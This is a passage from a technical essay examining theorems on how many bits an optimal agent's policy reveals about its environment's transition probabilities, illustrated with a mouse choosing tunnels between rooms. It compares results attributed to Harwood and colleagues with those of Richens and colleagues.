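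A far-sighted mouse reveals no more bits than this short-sighted one, but it reveals different facts. The short-sighted mouse's choice shows which action is most likely to reach the cheese on the next step. A far-sighted mouse might prefer an action that leads to a state one step away from the cheese, so its choice is evidence about a mixture of the action's immediate results and what happens later.

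### Bits without bounds

Harwood and colleagues' theorem includes agents that act for only one step, provided that they might start in any state, and such an agent still reveals n log m bits. This seems to conflict with Richens and colleagues' theorem about short-sighted agents, in which the behaviour of an agent that is optimal for every one-step goal doesn't narrow the range of any single transition probability, which could still be anything from 0 to 1.

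Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns whether the policy rules out any value of one probability. The other theorem uses mutual information, which also includes evidence that makes some values less likely without ruling them out, and evidence about how several probabilities compare. The mouse's choice of tunnel provides both of these additional kinds of evidence, but it doesn't rule out any value of either tunnel's probability.

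Richens and colleagues' proof relies on environments where all policies tie, but Harwood and colleagues' observer assigns these environments zero probability because they have zero volume.

Richens and colleagues' result doesn't depend on these improbable ties. One-step choices depend only on the differences between actions. If we shrink all the differences to a millionth of their size, every choice stays the same, and we can then set the probability in question to any value strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the mouse would choose the left tunnel whether the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3 or 0.0002 and 0.0001. Without ties we lose only the extreme values; a tunnel that is strictly better than another, for instance, can't have a probability of exactly 0.

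Optimal policies for more one-step goals give more bits about the environment, but they still don't bound its transition probabilities. With three states, two actions and a single one-step reward, the policy gives 1 bit per state. If the agent can instead pursue every one-step goal, the observer learns which action is more likely to reach each of the three next states. The same action can't be more likely to reach all three, so there are six possible patterns. These are equally likely under the uniform prior, so the policies give log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits per state. Shrinking the differences between the two actions' transition probabilities would leave all these choices unchanged, so the policies don't show how large the differences are. To get bounds, Richens and colleagues needed longer goals, such as the bets with the levers.

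### Which priors give the full figure

A uniform prior is a strong assumption about what environments are like, even though it sounds like a neutral way to express ignorance. With 20 states, it gives a particular action a chance of about 2 in a billion billion of leading to the same next state at least 90% of the time. An observer with this prior is almost certain that the environment is not a maze, where a step to the left usually takes the mouse one square to the left.

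The theorem doesn't depend on this opinion. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any prior that stays the same when one relabels the actions. Such a prior could give more weight to environments where each action nearly always leads to one particular state.

The symmetry has to hold in each state separately, because the proof relabels the actions in some states and not in others. Suppose the observer of the two rooms knows that the better tunnel is on the same side in both, but not which side. Swapping left and right in both rooms would not change this observer's beliefs. But the mouse can only go left in both or right in both, so its policy gives 1 bit instead of 2. Driving has the same redundancy, because a steering wheel works the same way on every road.

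Ties must also have zero probability. If the observer knows that each tunnel's destination never changes, and each tunnel is equally likely to lead to either room, then the two tunnels in a room have the same destination half the time. A mouse that flips a coin in these cases reveals only half a bit per room, or 1 bit in total.

For other priors, n log m is only an upper limit on the average number of bits. If the observer is already 90% sure in each room that the left tunnel is better, and these beliefs are independent, the policy gives 0.94 bits on average instead of 2. A particular policy can still exceed the limit. If the mouse goes right in one of these rooms, which has a probability of 10%, the observer gains log 10, or 3.3 bits, from this single choice. Under a uniform prior, every policy gives exactly n log m bits.

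### Agents and goals outside the theorem

Harwood and colleagues leave rewards that depend on actions to future work. Such rewards break the symmetry, because swapping two action labels would also swap their rewards. Suppose a mouse looks one step ahead, cheese is worth 1, and the left tunnel always contains a crumb worth 0.5. The mouse then goes right only if the right tunnel's chance of leading to cheese exceeds the left's by more than 0.5. The prior probability of this is 1/8, so the mouse's choice gives 0.54 bits of information about the tunnels instead of 1. If the crumb were worth 1 or more, the mouse would always go left and its choice would give no information about them.

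A goal whose value depends only on the transition probabilities can still make all policies equally good, so the result doesn't hold for every such goal, as the paper's conclusion suggests it does. If the mouse only has to reach room 2 eventually, it succeeds with certainty under every policy in almost every environment. All policies are then optimal, and learning that one of them is optimal gives 0 bits. A mouse that wants to spend as much time as possible with the cheese does worse if it takes a wrong tunnel in either room, so each of its choices is evidence about the environment.

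Agents that sometimes choose at random can reveal more than the theorem's figure. Suppose the mouse looks one step ahead, has a temperature of 1 and takes the left tunnel 60% of the time. The left tunnel's chance of leading to cheese must then exceed the right tunnel's by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The observer can conclude that the left tunnel leads to cheese at least 41% of the time and the right one at most 59%. A perfect optimiser's one-step choice never gives such a bound. Exact frequencies determine real numbers, so they carry infinitely many bits. But in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, they provide only 80 equations for 1,900 unknowns.

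An agent that is slightly worse than optimal reveals less. Harwood and colleagues ask how much less but don't answer. The answer is easy to calculate for a mouse that looks one step ahead and makes a single choice between two tunnels. Suppose its choice may fall short of the best expected reward by up to δ. When the two probabilities differ by more than δ, which happens with probability (1 − δ)², the mouse must still choose correctly. It reveals least if it flips a coin in all other cases, and its choice then carries (1 − δ)² bits, or 0.81 bits when δ is 0.1. With many states and a long horizon, the loss of information could be much larger, because an agent can choose badly in states it rarely visits and still earn nearly the maximum total reward.

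The theorem also assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in. If the two rooms look identical to the mouse, and it has no memory and never chooses at random, it has to use the same side in both. The argument from swapped labels still works if the labels are swapped in both rooms at once, so the policy carries 1 bit instead of 2.

Memory has the opposite effect, because an agent that uses its history has many more possible policies. Over a fixed number of steps, Harwood and colleagues' optimal policy is the best only among those that ignore how many steps remain. An agent that counts the steps can do better, with a separate list of actions for each step. The list for the last step alone carries n log m bits. The other lists may add more, but in the two rooms they add nothing because the same tunnels are best at every step.

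*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that face a family of environments with different dynamics and must use their memory of past experience to infer which one they are in. Suppose a mouse tries both tunnels many times and then keeps to the better one. It follows this rule in every environment, so an observer who learns the rule gains no information about the tunnels. The mouse's memory of its trials holds that information, and an observer can infer it by watching which tunnel the mouse settles on.

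Harwood and colleagues list allowing for random choices and hidden states as next steps for their theorem. Cifuentes and Nayebi have done both for goal-conditioned agents. The July 2026 version of Harwood and colleagues' paper has a new title, and no one seems to have published a reply.

### A minimum or a maximum

Harwood and colleagues describe n log m bits as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that an optimal agent needs. They have also suggested reading it as an upper bound on what an observer could deduce about an agent's world model from its behaviour.

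The argument for the first reading is that something inside an agent must produce its actions. Suppose an engineer builds an optimal agent for each environment. The policies carry n log m bits about the environments, so whatever produces the policies must carry at least as many. This holds for any design. Harwood and colleagues state that they make no claim about the form this information takes.

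The bound applies to a process that reliably produces optimal agents, not to a single agent. Suppose someone builds a robot for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions by picking the action for each state at random. In one environment out of 95 trillion, this robot will be optimal by luck. An observer who learns that it is optimal still gains 46.4 bits, but these bits come from learning that the policy suits the environment, since the builder used no information about the environment.

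The minimum of 46.4 bits is also very small. It fits in six bytes, as a list of which action to take in each state. Such a list puts no bounds on any single transition probability, so it isn't a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. In their objection to Conant and Ashby's theorem, they write that they don't regard a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

That criticism only partly applies to the new theorem. Conant and Ashby's shut valve succeeds at any pressure, so its success gives no information about the pressure. A mouse that always goes left is optimal in only a quarter of the possible two-room environments, so its policy carries 2 bits about the environment, as much as any other policy, even though it is constant. The theorem does measure information about the environment, but calling that information a "world model" overstates it.

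The second reading is better supported, because the ceiling holds without the uniform prior or any assumption about how the agent became optimal. An agent with a perfect simulator of its environment reveals no more through its policy than an agent with a six-byte list, so an observer who finds only 46.4 bits in the policy can't conclude that the agent knows only that much.

An observer could tell these two agents apart by changing the reward. Suppose each room has three tunnels and someone moves the cheese from room 2 to room 1. A mouse with only a list would keep using the old tunnels until it had explored again, while a mouse with an accurate model could switch at once to the tunnels least likely to lead to room 2. The second mouse's original policy identified the tunnel in each room most likely to lead to room 2, which gave log 3, or 1.58 bits, per room. Its new policy identifies which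 of the two remaining tunnels is least likely to lead there, which adds 1 bit per room.
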